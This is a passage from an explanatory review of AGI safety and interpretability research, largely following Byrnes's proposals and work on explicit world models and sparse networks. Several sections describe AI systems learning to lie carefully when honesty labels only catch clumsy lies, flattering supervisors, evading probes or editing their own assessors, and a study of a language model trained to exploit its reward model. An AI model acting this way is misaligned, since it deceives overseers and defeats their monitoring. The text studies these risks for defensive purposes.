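The results for prediction were mixed. In three of the 14 decisions, participants with both kinds of explanation did worst and those with neither did best. Some in the first group tried to consider everything they had seen, while people with no explanation could rely on a simple rule such as "it attacks the weakest enemy". In another decision, everyone who saw only the bars was wrong. The agent's own health mattered there, and the bars didn't show it.

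The bars were more useful for finding a fault. The trained agent appeared never to attack a friendly unit if it had another choice, yet its bars often showed large predicted losses from damage to friends, even for attacks on enemies. During training, the agent had sometimes acted at random and hit its own side. Those accidents stopped when training ended, but the value estimates still reflected them, which makes this a real case of values that are wrong because the policy has changed. Only eight participants noticed the fault, and all eight had seen the bars.

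Later studies asked people to judge what an agent preferred. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) found that reward bars improved these judgements in both a driving simulation and Pacman. Adding short clips of the agent's most important moments didn't improve them further. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) tested the bars alongside a method that shows what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. In its studies, with 147 and 50 participants, people who got both explanations did better.

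Such judgements are an easy test of the bars, which almost display the answer. One participant in the 2022 study remarked that the graph clearly showed which pills the agent preferred. Predicting actions is much closer to what a safety team needs, and the evidence that the bars help with this is weaker. However, an AGI's programmers would know far more than these participants did, and could spend more than a few minutes on each important decision.

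### Finding and editing goals in trained agents

Byrnes has also considered changing an agent's values directly. In his 2023 plan, programmers would play videos to an AGI, note which neurons became active when someone said "human flourishing", and give that pattern a very high valence. They might set all other valences to zero. *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* recommends this plan as specific and practical. Byrnes himself calls it mediocre, though he still listed it as one of his two general approaches in *My AGI safety research* (2025).

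One difficulty is that the pattern might mean "a person saying the words 'human flourishing'", so Byrnes would check when the neurons were active and what they connected to before changing anything. Another is that an AGI with no other values might not bother to recharge its batteries. It could in principle work out that a charged battery serves human flourishing, but he expects that a real agent would also need values attached to useful steps. Those steps might then become goals in their own right.

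Researchers have tried simpler versions of such edits. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Jacob Hilton and colleagues studied an agent that plays a platform game called CoinRun. They traced its value estimates to objects on the screen, such as coins and enemies. When they edited the network to make the agent blind to one kind of hazard, it failed more often because of that hazard, while other failures changed little.

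*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini et al., 2023) describes an agent that had learned to reach cheese that was always near the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers found eleven channels in the network that tracked the cheese, and they could partly control where the agent went by changing them. The agent represented the goal in several places, rather than in a single entry for "cheese" with a value attached, and it pursued different goals in different situations. Both would make Byrnes's edit harder.

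In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, failed. People could describe the objective in words, and it was discussed in the training documents, so it was easier to find than a goal that an AGI had developed from its own experience would be.

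### Dopamine neurons

Byrnes later came to believe that the brain already does roughly what he proposed in 2021. Recordings from monkeys in the 1990s had supported a simpler account, in which dopamine neurons all signal the same prediction error, firing more when things go better than expected and less when things go worse. On that account, the brain could learn only one value because it would have a single error to learn from.

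Later recordings showed more variety in what dopamine neurons respond to. William Menegas and colleagues found in 2018 that dopamine neurons connected to the rear of the striatum in mice respond to threats and help the animal avoid them. In 2019, Ben Engelhard and colleagues reported that dopamine neurons in mice running through a virtual maze responded to different things, including the mouse's position and movement.

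*Reward Bases* (Millidge et al., 2024) proposes a model very close to Byrnes's. It learns a separate value for each kind of reward, such as food and water, and weights these values by current need, so an animal that becomes thirsty could change its preferences immediately. The model predicts that some dopamine neurons signal errors about food more than others do. The team checked this against earlier recordings and found that some neurons responded more to cues for food and others to cues for drink, but the data came from only one monkey.

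Other explanations need only one kind of reward. Will Dabney and colleagues (2020) proposed that some dopamine neurons are optimistic and others pessimistic, and that together they represent the whole range of likely rewards. Suppose an animal gets 1 or 5 drops of juice with equal probability. A neuron that gives positive errors three times as much weight as negative ones settles on an estimate of 4, since 3 × (5 − 4) = 4 − 1. A neuron with the opposite weighting settles on 2. A reward of 3 drops then produces a negative error in the first neuron and a positive error in the second, although both track juice.

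Rachel Lee and colleagues (2024) suggest instead that each neuron calculates its error from different information. If one neuron's prediction depends on what the mouse sees and another's on its speed, their errors will differ even for the same reward.

To distinguish these theories, researchers would have to vary the kind of reward as well as its amount and the cues for it. Programmers could give an AGI separate value estimates whichever theory is correct. The biology would mainly help show that a capable brain can work this way without performing much worse.

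### What the labels reward

Training a Thought Assessor for honesty requires labels, and people can only label the lies they detect. Suppose trainers mark a statement as dishonest when they catch a lie and as honest otherwise, and they catch 90% of clumsy lies and 5% of careful ones. A Thought Assessor that fits these labels perfectly will give clumsy lies a dishonesty score of 0.90 and careful lies a score of 0.05. The score would measure the chance of getting caught, despite being named "dishonest", so an AGI that avoided high scores would learn to lie carefully.

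Byrnes hopes that caution might help. If the labels fit both "dishonest" and "caught being dishonest", an AGI could avoid thoughts that match either. This works only if the labels are consistent with both readings, and each time trainers mark a careful lie as honest, that label is evidence against "dishonest", the reading they intended.

Trainers could avoid missing lies by using scripted videos in which they know who is lying, but this creates what Byrnes calls the first-person problem. An Assessor that has learned to recognise Alice deceiving Bob may not respond when the AGI itself plans to deceive someone. If programmers made the AGI dislike deception in general, it might try to take control of people to stop them from lying. Byrnes instead wants it to dislike its own deception in particular.

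The alternative is to let the AGI act and label its actions, which could be dangerous and would bring back the problem of undetected lies. One of Byrnes's readers suggested showing the AGI labelled videos of itself. That might help it connect the labels with its own actions, but an observer can see only what it did, and sincere help can look the same as help meant to gain someone's trust. Byrnes wrote in 2026 that he had a vague idea of how to solve the first-person problem but little hope that it would work.

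### Plans that exploit the scores

Even with good labels and no drift, planning will tend to select plans that the Assessors overrate. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good, and the errors in their scores follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the highest score will be overrated by about 3.2 on average. A plan that was actually better by 2 and scored without error would usually lose to it. Searching more plans increases the average overrating of the winner.

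Byrnes describes the Thought Assessors as adversaries of the part of the brain that produces thoughts, because the two learn from different signals. When his boss once shouted at him, he badly wanted not to cry, but his Assessors triggered tears anyway. People can't directly control these reactions, but they can influence them by choosing what to imagine. An AGI might be able to change its Assessors by editing its own code.

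Assessors used only for monitoring should remain more reliable, because the AGI gains nothing by producing thoughts that mislead them. It would gain from misleading them if programmers punished it for what the assessors recorded, as with the language models that learned to evade probes.

Even a correct breakdown could fail to reveal a dangerous plan. If the chemistry AGI had a drive for its supervisor's approval, a plan to write an excellent report and a plan to flatter the supervisor skilfully might both score 6 for approval and 2 for progress. The programmer would know why the AGI liked each plan but not what it was going to do. A sudden rise in the approval score might justify a closer look, but finding the flattery would require reading the thought itself.

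### Detecting unfamiliar cases

Byrnes's main reply to these problems is his proposed alarm for unfamiliar thoughts. He suggests four signs that could set it off:

- A Thought Assessor gives a wide range of possible scores instead of a confident one.
- Assessors that usually agree begin to disagree in new ways.
- The valence error switches repeatedly between positive and negative, as if the AGI were torn between two views of the same plan.
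- The world model settles on an interpretation that it considers very improbable.

These signs would probably catch some plans that exploit an Assessor's mistakes, since many such plans would be strange. They would not catch an agent that lies carefully, because an Assessor trained on thousands of undetected lies would give the next one a low dishonesty score with complete confidence, and the situation would be familiar.

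Since programmers would struggle to examine every alarm, Byrnes also considers an AGI that wants to ask for guidance when it is unsure. It could use all its intelligence to recognise and explain doubtful cases. But its wish to ask would be another learned preference with doubtful cases of its own, such as when the supervisor is drunk or the question steers the supervisor towards the answer the AGI prefers.

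The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that such an AGI would tend to correct itself, because an AGI that wants to be helpful will also want to fix whatever makes it less helpful. Byrnes doubts this because, if the AGI's idea of what people want began to drift, it would use the altered idea to judge whether anything needed fixing.

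## World models built from explicit variables and programs

Programmers could check an AGI's values more easily if its world model took a form people already know how to read, such as a causal diagram or a computer program. Researchers have built models of this kind for decades and often present them as more interpretable than neural networks.

### A model with five variables

A graphical model represents each variable as a node and each direct influence as an arrow. Every node has a table that gives its probabilities for each combination of values its direct causes can take. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory, uses the example of a slippery pavement. The probabilities here are made up.

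| Variable | Direct causes | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Dry season | None | 50% |
| Sprinkler on | Season | 50% in the dry season, 10% in the rainy season |
| Rain | Season | 10% in the dry season, 60% in the rainy season |
| Pavement wet | Sprinkler, rain | 100% if either occurs, otherwise 0% |
| Pavement slippery | Wetness | 80% if wet, otherwise 0% |

The arrows reduce how many numbers are needed to describe the probability of every combination of the five variables, from 2⁵ − 1 = 31 to 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 2 = 11.

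A reader can answer some questions from the arrows alone. For example, every path from the season to slipperiness passes through wetness, so someone who knows that the pavement is wet learns nothing more about slipperiness from the season.

Other questions take a little arithmetic. Averaged over the two seasons, the probability of rain is 35%, the probability that the sprinkler is on is 30%, and the probability of both is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.055. If someone sees the sprinkler running, the probability of rain falls to 0.055 / 0.30 ≈ 18%, because a running sprinkler suggests the dry season. If they switch it on themselves, the probability of rain stays at 35%, because switching on a sprinkler doesn't change the season. A reader gets this second answer by deleting the graph's arrow from season to sprinkler.

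The model is also easy to edit. If the owner lays new paving that is slippery only 10% of the time when wet, a programmer has to change only one number in the model, and the overall probability of a slippery pavement falls from 48% to 6%. Researchers who edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome had much less control over which other answers changed.

### Removing the names

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), Wentworth points out that the mathematics doesn't use words such as "season" and "rain". The same graph could describe how the season affects the temperature of his room and how much he exercises, how those affect his sleep, and how his sleep affects his work the next day. Replacing the names with random strings wouldn't change the model's predictions. A reader could still calculate that X₃ has an 18% chance of being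 true when X₂ is true, but wouldn't know whether this was about rain or exercise.

With five variables, people could recover the names by comparing the model's activity with the world, since X₃ would switch on whenever it rained. A general world model would have too many variables for anyone to do this by hand. Byrnes imagines a data structure full of rules such as "ENTITY 92852384 implies ENTITY 8593483 with probability 0.36". This rule is explicit in that anyone can see which two entities it links, in which direction and how strongly, but nobody can tell from the rule alone what the entities represent. It might link wet pavement to slipperiness, or flattering a supervisor to getting a budget approved.

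The names make a similar difference in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), which studies how people and AI agents work out the rules of unfamiliar games. The paper represents a world model as a list of if-then rules. In one game, if gravity points up and the cell above is clear, then the player moves up. With numbers in place of the names, this rule becomes "if 41 and 87, then 19".

A larger graph also makes exact answers harder to get. A variable with 30 direct causes, each either true or false, needs a table with 2³⁰ rows (about 1.07 billion) unless the designers assume a simpler rule for combining the causes. In 1990, Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in graphical models is NP-hard, so the running time of every known method can grow exponentially with the size of the graph. Large models therefore usually rely on approximations, and an inspector who queried one would need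 to find out how accurate the approximation was.

### The dispute over labels

Wentworth concludes that deep learning is no less interpretable than logic or probability. In his view, interpreting a system means connecting its internal symbols to things in the world. A node labelled "tree" might not reliably represent trees, and checking whether it does is the same problem as checking what a neuron represents. He sees an advantage in neural networks, because nobody looks at an unlabelled neuron and assumes they know what it means. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) had already questioned the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not.

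A researcher who works on probabilistic programming (writing models as programs that involve chance) replied that names are only part of interpretability. People can follow a program's structure even if its variables have meaningless names, because people designed the set of programs the learner can choose from. Names might be added later. Language models can already suggest sensible replacements for deliberately scrambled names in code, and the same method might work on learned programs.

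The structure of a piece of code narrows down what it could be about, but may not settle it. Suppose a learned function multiplies a quantity by 1.05 each year and then subtracts 100. A language model might reasonably call the quantity "debt", with 5% interest and an annual repayment of 100. It could equally be a fish population that grows by 5% a year while a fleet catches 100 tonnes. As Wentworth argues, someone would have to trace the quantity back to what the system observes to choose between these names.

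The same researcher gave examples of large symbolic models that are useful and fairly legible: the Unity game engine, an epidemic simulator called GLEAMviz, and Pixar's RenderMan, which models how light forms an image. Perhaps no one understands the whole of any of them, but an engineer can find the part that handles shadows and change it. A useful model can therefore be legible with far more than five variables. However, people wrote these programs and chose the names and divisions as they went. For a learned model, automatic program synthesis would have to do this, and the researcher acknowledged that it was still in its infancy.

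Another participant argued that explicit models limit what a system can do internally. Discovering that a neural network was running a known inference algorithm on a huge graphical model would be a major advance in interpretability, even if researchers couldn't read the graph. Developers who use a graphical model directly start with that knowledge. Inspectors can then look for danger in the graph's contents and spend less time searching for unexpected computations. This is the best argument against Wentworth's title because it doesn't rely on labels.

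Byrnes agrees with Wentworth's main point but thinks the title is too strong. Suppose a task needs 5,000 unlabelled parameters in deep learning but only 5 in probabilistic programming. The probabilistic program is obviously easier to interpret. If the numbers are a quadrillion and a trillion, nobody can interpret either, although the ratio is the same. He suggests a better title would have said that logical and probabilistic systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too".

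He holds this view because he thinks an AGI's world model would have to cover things like the usual colour of tyres, when it is rude to wear white, and which theorem to try on a certain kind of problem. He doubts that anyone could automatically put English labels on the intuitions of a great physicist at work. On this view, choosing an explicit model would reduce the number of things to label, but there would still be too many to label.

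People disagree partly because they use one word for several abilities. Explicit structure helps with two of the three tests for reading a world model. It makes it easier to change a concept and follow its effects, and to predict behaviour once people know what the variables mean. It helps much less with the third test, finding a named concept such as "deceiving my supervisor".

### Whether rules about form would help

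In *Goal: Understand Intelligence* (2024), Mayer proposes designing the algorithms of intelligence directly instead of letting training produce them. He argues that even the rule about two unnamed entities would be a lot of progress, because people don't understand the internal structures of today's networks. Programmers could also impose general rules about form that make any learned model easier to read, as they do when they avoid "goto", a command that makes the order of a program's steps hard to follow.

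His example is modular arithmetic, which people use when they work out that five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. A neural network learned to do this with Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves. The same method written in Python would be harder to understand than the obvious program, which adds the numbers and takes the remainder. So writing a model as a program is not enough to make it easy to understand, because the learner also has to find the simple method.

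Byrnes objects that modular arithmetic is unrepresentative because the obvious program contains no unlabelled parameters. He suggests comparing an image classifier that has 100 million weights with one written in 5 million lines of Python with a million nonsense variable names. He thinks the Python would be only slightly less inscrutable. At 200 lines an hour, a programmer would need 25,000 hours, or 12.5 person-years, to read it once. A company could afford that for an image classifier, so Byrnes may understate Python's advantage in this case. But a single reading would not give the variables meaningful names, and an AGI would need to know much more than how to classify images.

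Byrnes also doubts that rules about the form of an AGI's knowledge would help with the most important distinctions it has to make, such as between advising a person and manipulating them. He expects this to be equally difficult whether the knowledge is in a graph or a neural network. He adds that a well-structured learner might need far less computing power. If so, many more people could run an AGI, which would make it harder to regulate. This is a reason to be careful about building such a system, but it doesn't affect whether people could read it.

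### Handwriting, puzzles and maps

Bayesian Program Learning, which Brenden Lake and colleagues published in 2015, represents a handwritten character as a short program for drawing it. The program sets the number of strokes, builds each from simple pen movements, and specifies how they join. Given one picture of an unfamiliar character, the system searches for programs that could have produced it. When tested on finding another drawing of the same character among 20 candidates, it was wrong 3.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for people and 8.0% for the best neural network tested.

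A person can read the result as a list of strokes and joins. However, the system had learned about pen movements from recordings of people drawing, and its designers had decided that characters consist of strokes. Byrnes accepts that this small model is legible but worries about a model of the whole world, which might be a billion times more complicated.

The recursive cortical network, which Dileep George and colleagues published in 2017, was partly inspired by the visual cortex. It represents an object's outline separately from its surface appearance, and builds large shapes from smaller ones. Neighbouring pieces of an outline constrain one another, so the network can follow a letter that overlaps another. After learning from a few clean letters, it solved about two-thirds of the distorted-text puzzles from reCAPTCHA, a system websites used to keep out bots. Earlier neural networks had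 needed millions of labelled puzzles. Someone inspecting the network can see which outline it assigned to each letter and how it separated overlapping letters.

George and colleagues applied a related idea to the hippocampus in 2021. An animal may see identical doors in several places, so it can't tell where it is from its current view alone. A clone-structured graph gives each observation several copies, or clones, such as door₁ and door₂. It learns which clones tend to follow which from a sequence of observations and actions. If a window always follows one door and a staircase always follows the other, the model can tell the doors apart by what comes before or after them.

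When the researchers drew the learned connections, the graph often reproduced the layout of the room. The model could also plan a detour when something blocked its usual route. Its nodes have partial labels by design, because each node is a clone assigned to a known observation. For example, if node 57 is a clone for "door", an inspector can identify which door it represents by looking at its neighbours. These labels require a fixed list of observations.

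An animal also has to recognize when it has moved to a different building. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) describes a model that keeps several explicit mappings between an abstract structure and particular places. The model infers which mapping is active and adds a new one when none of them explains the data well. An inspector could therefore see when the existing mappings no longer applied, which is one of the events an alarm for unfamiliar thoughts should detect.

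### AXIOM

*AXIOM* (2025) introduces a system that learns simple video games without any neural networks. It has four parts, all of them mixture models, which explain data by assigning each item to one of several components:

1. The first part groups pixels into objects and records each object's position, colour and shape.
2. The second assigns each object to a type, such as "ball", based on its colour and shape.
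3. The third holds a list of simple motions, such as falling or sliding, that all objects share. Each motion predicts an object's next state as a linear function of its current one.
4. The fourth predicts which motion comes next and what reward follows, using the object's type, the distance to the nearest object, that object's type and the agent's action.

If a ball at a height of 10 falls by 2 each step, the falling motion predicts heights of 8, 6 and 4. When the ball gets close to a paddle, the fourth part switches it to a bouncing motion, and the height rises again. The system plans by simulating many sequences like this and choosing actions that it predicts will lead to high reward or useful information.

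Each part adds a component when its existing ones fit a new observation too poorly. Suppose the best existing component gives the observation a probability density of 0.001, while an empty component would give it 0.01. If the setting that controls how readily the system adds components is 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. Since 0.001 is lower, the system creates a new component. Every 500 frames, it also tries to merge components of the fourth part that do the same job. This can turn several separate memories of losing points when a ball hit the bottom of the screen into one general rule.

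The researchers compared AXIOM with two neural systems, BBF and DreamerV3, on ten games of their own design. Each system had 10,000 steps to learn each game. The table shows the total reward, averaged over ten runs, for six of the games.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 |
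| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 |

AXIOM had the highest average in six of the ten games, shared the highest in two, and came last in Drive and Cross. These averages don't support the claim in *AXIOM* that the system earned higher or equal reward in every game. Some of the gaps, such as the one in Impact, are also within the variation between runs. With more practice, the neural systems eventually improved on the games where they had learned almost nothing, so the results mainly show that AXIOM learns faster.

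AXIOM used between 0.3 and 1.6 million parameters, depending on the game, compared with 6.47 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. Updating its model took 18 milliseconds per step, compared with 135 for BBF and 221 for DreamerV3. AXIOM's model was also more explicit, and it usually performed at least as well in these games.

People can read much of AXIOM's world model directly. The researchers plotted its predicted futures as coloured objects moving across the screen, and also plotted the components that predicted rewards and penalties. In the game Impact, the components that predicted a penalty clustered at the bottom of the screen, where the player misses the ball.

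The researchers also showed that knowing what a variable means allows a targeted repair. When they changed the objects' colours halfway through a game, AXIOM treated the objects as new types and had to relearn how they moved. The researchers then made it ignore colour and match the recoloured objects to the old types by shape, which restored its performance. To make the same repair in an ordinary network, an inspector would first have to find out whether it stored colour separately from shape, and where.

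The games suited this design well. Every object was a single-coloured shape, and *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (2025) notes that AXIOM assumes discrete objects, few interactions and roughly linear motion, as in arcade games. Performance improved in most of the ten games when the researchers also set by hand the distance at which objects interact. They had to choose a different distance for each game, and nobody could list the equivalent settings for an office or a friendship.

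### Code and touch

PoE-World, which Wasu Top Piriyakulkij and colleagues introduced in 2025, writes its world model as code. A language model looks at a short record of play and writes many small Python programs, each of which predicts one aspect of what happens next. The system then combines them by multiplication:

P(next state) ∝ p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × p₃^w₃ × …

Each p is one program's prediction, and each w is a learned weight that reflects how useful the program is. Suppose one program gives a 90% chance that a ball will move up, another gives 60%, and both have a weight of 1. The products are 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 for up and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for down, so the combined chance of moving up is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04) ≈ 93%. A program with a weight near zero has almost no effect, so the system can delete it.

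An agent that planned with the programs PoE-World learned could handle levels it had not seen in the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Neural agents usually need a huge amount of practice on Montezuma's Revenge because rewards are rare. But the comparison is not entirely fair, because PoE-World started with a list of objects and their positions, while most neural agents start with pixels.

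In PoE-World, a language model names the variables as it writes the code. This partly solves the problem of unnamed entities, but a program called "ladder" might do something slightly different from what its name suggests. An inspector can at least read the program and test it, which is easier than testing a description of a neuron. The method will work best for rules that a language model can already express, and less well for anything an AGI discovers that nobody has described.

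Monty, an open-source system from the Thousand Brains Project, is based on Jeff Hawkins's theory that each small column of the cortex learns models of whole objects. A sensor moves over an object, and a learning module records what the sensor detects at each location, relative to the object. Several modules then vote on the object's identity and orientation. In tests on 77 household objects, published in 2025, Monty learned quickly from a few views. It also remembered earlier objects as it learned new ones, while a vision transformer trained on the objects one after another tended to forget them.

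An inspector can plot Monty's stored points and see the shape of a mug, including its handle. This is useful evidence about how interpretable a brain-like AGI could be, because Monty's organisation is based on the cortex and its world model stays readable as it learns. So far it has mostly learned the shapes of physical objects. Hawkins thinks the cortex uses the same kind of map for abstract concepts such as democracy, but nobody has shown that a person could recognise such a concept in a plot of stored points as easily as they recognise a mug.

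### Who supplied the names

All six systems are legible largely because people, or a language model trained on human writing, supplied the basic concepts.

| System | What people supplied | What the system learned |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Program Learning | Strokes and ways to join them | How to draw each character |
| Recursive cortical network | Outlines and surfaces | The shape of each letter |
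| Clone-structured graph | The list of possible observations | Which places connect |
| AXIOM | Position, colour, shape and linear motion | Types of object and how they interact |
| PoE-World | A list of objects, and a language model to write code | Rules for what happens next |
| Monty | Features at locations | The shape of each object |

The designers worked in areas where people already know which variables matter, so their results don't test what would happen if a machine had to invent variables for debt, status or honesty. *AXIOM* lists its hand-built assumptions as a limitation and expresses hope that later versions will infer such assumptions from data. This would let the system handle more complex environments, but its variables could lose the names that now come from the designers' assumptions. For example, a learned equivalent of colour might mix colour and size.

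### Cyc and other reference models

One way around the naming problem is to write down a large amount of human knowledge first, then match the AGI's concepts to it. The best-known attempt to write down such knowledge is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984. By 2017, it held about 24.5 million rules and assertions, most of them written by hand in a formal language, and had taken more than 1,000 person-years of work.

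At 2,000 working hours a year, that comes to at least five minutes per assertion. If a person edits their world model five times a second, as Byrnes guesses, they make 24.5 million edits in about 57 days. Most of those edits are too trivial to include in Cyc, so the comparison exaggerates the gap, but it shows why he considers writing facts such as the colour of tyres into an AGI's source code impractical.

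A reference model can be separate from the AGI's own world model, so it could leave out most of what the AGI knows. It would be useful if it covered the few hundred concepts a safety team cares about most and enough neighbouring concepts to identify them. Byrnes expected matches between the two models to be fuzzy. The translations between text embeddings suggest that structure alone can identify whole texts when the two embedding spaces are similar enough. Nobody has shown that structure alone can match a learned world model to a hand-written one like Cyc, whose structure reflects what its authors found convenient to write in logic.

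### Proofs about a world model

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a different use for explicit models in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach has three parts: a world model, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof, or at least a quantified bound on the risk. For example, a verifier might show that a chemical plant's controller has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a spill in any year.

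The proof applies to the world model, so it is only as reliable as that model. If a model of a plant leaves out a corroded valve, the verifier can produce a valid proof that doesn't apply to the real plant. The authors discuss world models that range from learned black boxes to explicit programs audited by experts, and treat the latter as safer. Engineers could probably write and check most of the relevant variables for a plant. Byrnes thinks this won't work for an AGI that acts freely in the world, because no formal system will contain the real world. The approach therefore seems better suited to a machine with a narrow job than to the general agent Byrnes describes.

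In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would have no goals of its own. One part would produce theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. The system would consider many theories at once, so its estimates could reflect disagreement among them. For example, if two equally supported theories put the chance that a drug is safe at 10% and 90%, the system would report 50% instead of choosing one theory and being overconfident.

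People could read the theories if the system wrote them as clear causal statements. But a neural network would probably estimate the probabilities, because nobody can calculate them exactly for a large set of theories. An inspector might then understand every statement in an answer without knowing why the network gave it a high probability. Scientist AI would also have no drives, unlike a brain-like AGI, so developers couldn't simply use it as a more legible version of Byrnes's design.

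### Standalone world models

Ruthenis's 2025 proposal, *Research Agenda*, is more ambitious. He wants to build a world model that is powerful enough to help solve the alignment problem, has no agent attached, and is written in symbols people can follow. Understanding it would be difficult, like learning a vast codebase and a new area of physics from a textbook, but people already know how to do both.

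Ruthenis's argument starts from compression. Suppose a dataset describes 1,000 tyres, of which 990 are black. Stating once that tyres are black and listing the ten exceptions takes less space than recording every tyre's colour. He expects the shortest description of a large and varied dataset to contain many such general statements, arranged in levels, with each piece of shared information stored only once. People break up complicated things in a similar way, for example when they think of a body as organs, tissues and cells.

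He would make the result readable by measuring its length in a language that people know, such as Python. The compressor would have to define any new concepts from old ones, and the shortest definitions should be a series of simple steps that a reader could follow back to familiar terms. A neural network would be a long definition, because the description would have to list every weight.

The penalty may be too small to exclude neural networks, though. Suppose the best explicit model compresses a huge collection of text to 100 gigabytes, and adding an opaque network reduces that by another 2%, or 2 gigabytes. If the network has fewer than a billion weights at two bytes each, it takes up less space than it saves, so the shortest description would include it. Ruthenis would reply that if the world has the structure he expects, an explicit model should capture the same regularities in fewer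 bytes. His proposal depends on this, and the success of language models doesn't settle it, since the regularities they capture may or may not have a shorter explicit form.

He divides the remaining work into three problems. The first is to learn an abstraction from many examples of the parts that make it up, such as learning the concept of a cell from its molecules. He considers the theory for this well developed. The second is to recognise a known abstraction when it appears in different data, as when the same person appears in a photograph and a letter. He has a conceptual account of this but no formal one. These two problems depend on each other, because a learner needs many examples of the same thing to find an abstraction, but must already know some abstractions to recognise that two pieces of data are examples of the same thing. The third problem is therefore to divide raw data into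 suitable examples automatically, for which he has only preliminary ideas.

A researcher in program induction, the automatic discovery of programs that explain data, objected that the plan seems to need a major revolution in the field, or even a complete solution to program induction. Ruthenis answered that he doesn't intend to improve existing program-induction tools. He compared this to the invention of the car, which let people travel faster without any advance in horse breeding. Neural networks could search for the model by any method that works, as long as the final product is symbolic.

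The researcher replied that people in program induction have used neural methods for years and proposed hierarchical representations for decades. They also asked whether research on natural abstractions had produced any practical algorithms. Ruthenis chose to give his full reasons in private, so he hasn't answered the objection publicly. He optimistically estimated that the work would take three to five years. Small systems such as PoE-World show that a neural network can produce a symbolic model, but these models are very far from one that people could use to learn how to repair a brain.

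Byrnes raised a different objection, that a good world model may need an agent to build it. Someone could keep learning about wrinkled shirts forever, such as whether the wrinkles in wool depend on what the sheep ate. Only a system that wants something has a reason to investigate some questions and ignore the rest. Ruthenis replied that people could choose the data, and that a model doesn't have to store every possible idea in advance. Someone who understands "triangular" and "lightbulb" can imagine a triangular lightbulb when they need to, and a human operator could likewise decide which concepts to combine.

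This answer is reasonable when the operator knows roughly what they are looking for. For example, a chemist could choose the data on a disease and ask the model about possible treatments. The answer is weaker when the solution depends on concepts that nobody has yet, because the operator would first have to find them in the model and understand them well enough to see their relevance.

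## Design choices that could make a brain-like network easier to inspect

Designers who can't write an AGI's world model in symbols can still choose the kind of neural network that learns it. Slot attention and separate values for each drive build in some structure that people can read. Other choices let the network find its own structure but limit its wiring, its activity or when it learns. A fair test of these choices compares networks that perform equally well, because a network that has learned less is likely to be easier to read regardless of its design.

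### Sparse connections

In an ordinary transformer, nearly all the possible connections between one layer and the next have some strength. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero:

1. They made an ordinary training update.
2. In each weight matrix, they kept the largest weights and set the rest to zero.
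3. They repeated this throughout training, keeping fewer weights as it went on.

In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A layer connecting 1,000 units to 4,000 neurons has 4 million possible weights, so at that sparsity each neuron would have an average of one input.

The team then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still perform the task when they froze the rest of the model at its average activity. At equal overall performance, circuits in the sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits in the dense ones.

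The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One unit detects an opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first unit to find the mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text instead of counting them. Two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 give 0.05, the same as one in 20. Gao and colleagues predicted from this mechanism that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

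The researchers picked three circuits that looked simple, and interpreting each by hand took about a day. At that rate, interpreting a million behaviours would take 4,000 person-years. In a comment on leogao's 2025 post about the work, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to the circuits behind a system's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than a few neurons.

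Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. If a dense model cost $10 million to train, a sparse model of similar ability would cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. Making sparse models wider improved the trade-off between ability and legibility, but it was hard to keep them legible beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists both problems.

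A less compute-intensive use might be to train a sparse model as a readable companion to a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained translators between the two, changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark, and carried the change over to the dense model, which became much more likely to produce the other mark. They suggest building such companions for narrow but important subjects, such as deception.

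The cortex is also sparsely connected, since each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others. But each neuron still has thousands of connections, whereas the four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 in total. A brain-like AGI as sparse as the cortex could therefore still have neurons that are very hard to interpret.

### Whether the small circuits are real

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with three language tasks. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of them, but the result was weaker on the third. However, the search for circuits could also find ones that weren't there. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the model had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, although the model had no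 reason to have learned it. By comparison, a circuit for choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes.

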